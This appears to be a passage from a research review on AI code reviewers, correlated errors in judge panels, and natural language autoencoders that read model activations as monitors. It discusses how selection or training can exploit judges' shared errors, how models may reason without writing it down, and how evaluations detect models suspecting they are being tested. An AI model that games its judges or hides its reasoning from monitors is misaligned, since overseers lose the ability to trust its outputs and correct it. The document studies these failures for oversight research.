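Small experiments on code review by Zietsman (2026) had mixed results. Zietsman argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself, and planted bugs in short programs to see which ones reviewers would miss. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. Claude had also written the code, so using the same model to write and review code doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will miss its bugs.

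The results differed for bugs that only someone who knows a particular industry's rules would notice. Four reviewers each examined five programs containing such bugs five times.

| Program | Claude | OpenAI Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
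| Ship identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Electricity bill | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Adding Gemini to a panel of the other three would have caught the fuel bug only if one objection were enough, since a majority vote would have overruled it. No combination would have caught the error in the diagnosis codes. Asking the same model again was almost useless, because all five runs gave the same result in 19 of the 20 combinations of program and reviewer.

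Tests written from the specifications caught all five bugs, but whoever wrote them knew what the bugs were. Amazon Q also runs on a Claude model, so the panel had only three model families. The experiment used only five chosen bugs, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss the same bugs in ordinary code. It does show that adding another company's model can help if that model knows a rule the first one doesn't, but when no model knows the rule, reviewers need a reference to check against.

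### Searching for what every judge approves

The faulty outputs discussed so far were fixed in advance. A developer may instead generate many answers and keep the one that a panel scores highest, or train a model to produce answers that score well. The panel's scoring errors then matter more, because both methods favor answers that the panel wrongly scores highly. In earlier work with a single judge, an image generator learned to write the number of animals into the picture instead of drawing that many animals.

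Afrin and Shihab analyse what happens with a panel. They treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error, and in the simplest case the error has two parts:

error of judge j = c + uⱼ

Here c is common to all n judges, while uⱼ belongs to judge j alone. Both vary from one answer to the next. Averaging leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/n

so more judges reduce the individual part and leave the common part unchanged. Disagreement among the judges depends only on the individual part. An invented choice between three answers shows the consequence.

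| Answer | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Flaw that misleads one judge | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw that misleads all three | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the judges' scores rules out the second answer but selects the third, on which the judges agree perfectly, so a rule that sends disputed cases to a person would not flag it. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this. If we add any amount h to an answer's true quality and subtract h from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Solving the problem therefore requires an outside measure of quality.

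They also limit how much damage a search can do. Suppose the averaged error has variance v, and a program picks the best of K answers. Leaving aside any constant error that affects all the answers equally, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

√(2v · ln K)

This holds if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The table gives the limit in units of one judge's standard error. The "K = 20,000" column matches the number of words from which CLIP-Dissect chooses a neuron's label.

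| Panel | v | K = 32 | K = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Four judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

These are upper limits, and the real overstatement may be much smaller. It probably is for a list of words, because the errors for "dog" and "puppy" are likely to be similar, so 20,000 words offer fewer than 20,000 separate chances to find an error. But the table shows that adding related judges is a poor defence, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited panel lowers the limit by only 29 per cent.

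Real panels still help a little. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school-level maths problems, and used up to five judges to pick one answer per problem. Averaging five judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a typical single judge and reduced how much the judges overstated the chosen answer's quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a plain average. The average picked a correct answer for only 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had a correct answer among the 32.

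When a researcher estimates each judge's error by subtracting an outside measure, such as a human rating, any mistake in that rating enters every difference and looks like an error that all the judges share. Crowd workers mislabelled 23 per cent of images in the trial for *Beyond Top Activations*, and their mistakes could make scorers look more alike than they are. Two outside measures with independent errors would allow a correction, but such pairs are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two models as stand-ins for true quality, and the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

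### How far the comparison with embedding scorers holds

The formulas apply to any checker, including SigLIP and CLIP, but the measured correlations don't transfer because they come from language models answering questions in text. Nobody has published equivalent correlations for dual encoders that score explanations.

A language-model judge also gives a researcher more ways to check and guide its scoring. For "a red tin next to a blue bottle", a dual encoder returns one similarity score without a reason. A researcher can ask a language model which tin it means, tell it to ignore writing in the picture, or give it a list of facts to check against. If it gets the colours wrong, its answer may reveal the mistake.

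When an AI judge gives reasons for its verdict, the same model produces both. In Zietsman's fuel example, the program had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule and declared the program correct. Zietsman also cites a 2025 study by Jin and Chen in which more complex prompts led models to misjudge more often whether code met its requirements. Questioning a judge helps much less with something the model has learned wrongly than with careless errors and unclear instructions.

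The dual encoder has the advantage of giving the same similarity score every time for the same input, so a test with planted units shows how it will behave on similar images later. A language model's verdict can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, favoured whichever image came first.

A neuron in a finished image classifier doesn't change in response to its explanation's score, so only the explainer can exploit the scorer's errors. But training can change a language model's behaviour to raise its judge's score, which allows far more ways to exploit the judge's errors than choosing a list of words does.

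### Turning a model's activations into text

Tools that use language models to describe other language models' internal activity involve both explanation scoring and AI oversight. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

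One published tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It uses three copies of the same language model:

- The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
- The explainer receives the activations at one point in the text and describes them in words.
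- The scorer, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, receives the description and tries to reconstruct the activations.

If h is the original vector of activations, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average vector, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The explainer and scorer first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then train together to raise the score, which reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

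This is simulation scoring with a vector in place of a single activation, and related models fill all three roles. The explainer and scorer also adapt to each other, which Oikarinen and Weng wanted to avoid when they asked for separate models. Suppose the explainer writes "mentions King Jungjong" for any text about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The scorer can learn that this phrase goes with the dynasty in general and reconstruct the activations well. The explanation then gets a high score even when the text mentions no king.

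Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the scorer appears to rely on the words' ordinary meanings. These tests can't detect the error about the king, because a French translation would still name him.

Other results suggest that the score does little to prevent such errors. The explanations often contained false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstruction score rose. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims on a related subject did more harm than removing unrelated false claims, as we would expect if the scorer uses related claims even when they are false. The differences were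 noisy, and the researchers consider the scorer only a weak check on any single claim.

Some researchers read the explanations for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several points in the text. Recurring claims were more often true in their tests. However, a bias that affects the explainer throughout a text would also recur, so repetition is weaker evidence than agreement from an unrelated method.

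Claude models also did much of the checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which claims about the text were true, and the researchers found it generally reliable but sometimes wrong. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand for signs that a model suspected it was in a test, and they agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent. This shows that the grader read the explanations as people do, but it does not show that the explanations were right about the target model.

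Better evidence comes from cases where the answer can be checked without the reconstruction score. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found English translations of foreign prompts paired with untranslated answers. In another test, an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the explanations and less than 3 per cent without them.

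The explanations can also reveal things that a monitor of written reasoning misses, even though both come from the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, more than 5 per cent of transcripts had explanations showing such suspicion, and in 7 of those 10 the written reasoning never mentioned a test. In an evaluation about blackmail, the written reasoning showed suspicion more often than the explanations did, partly because the researchers examined only 50 points in each long response. The two methods seem to miss different cases, which makes a second checker worth having. But nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so these results don't show how often either method misses suspicion or how correlated their misses are.
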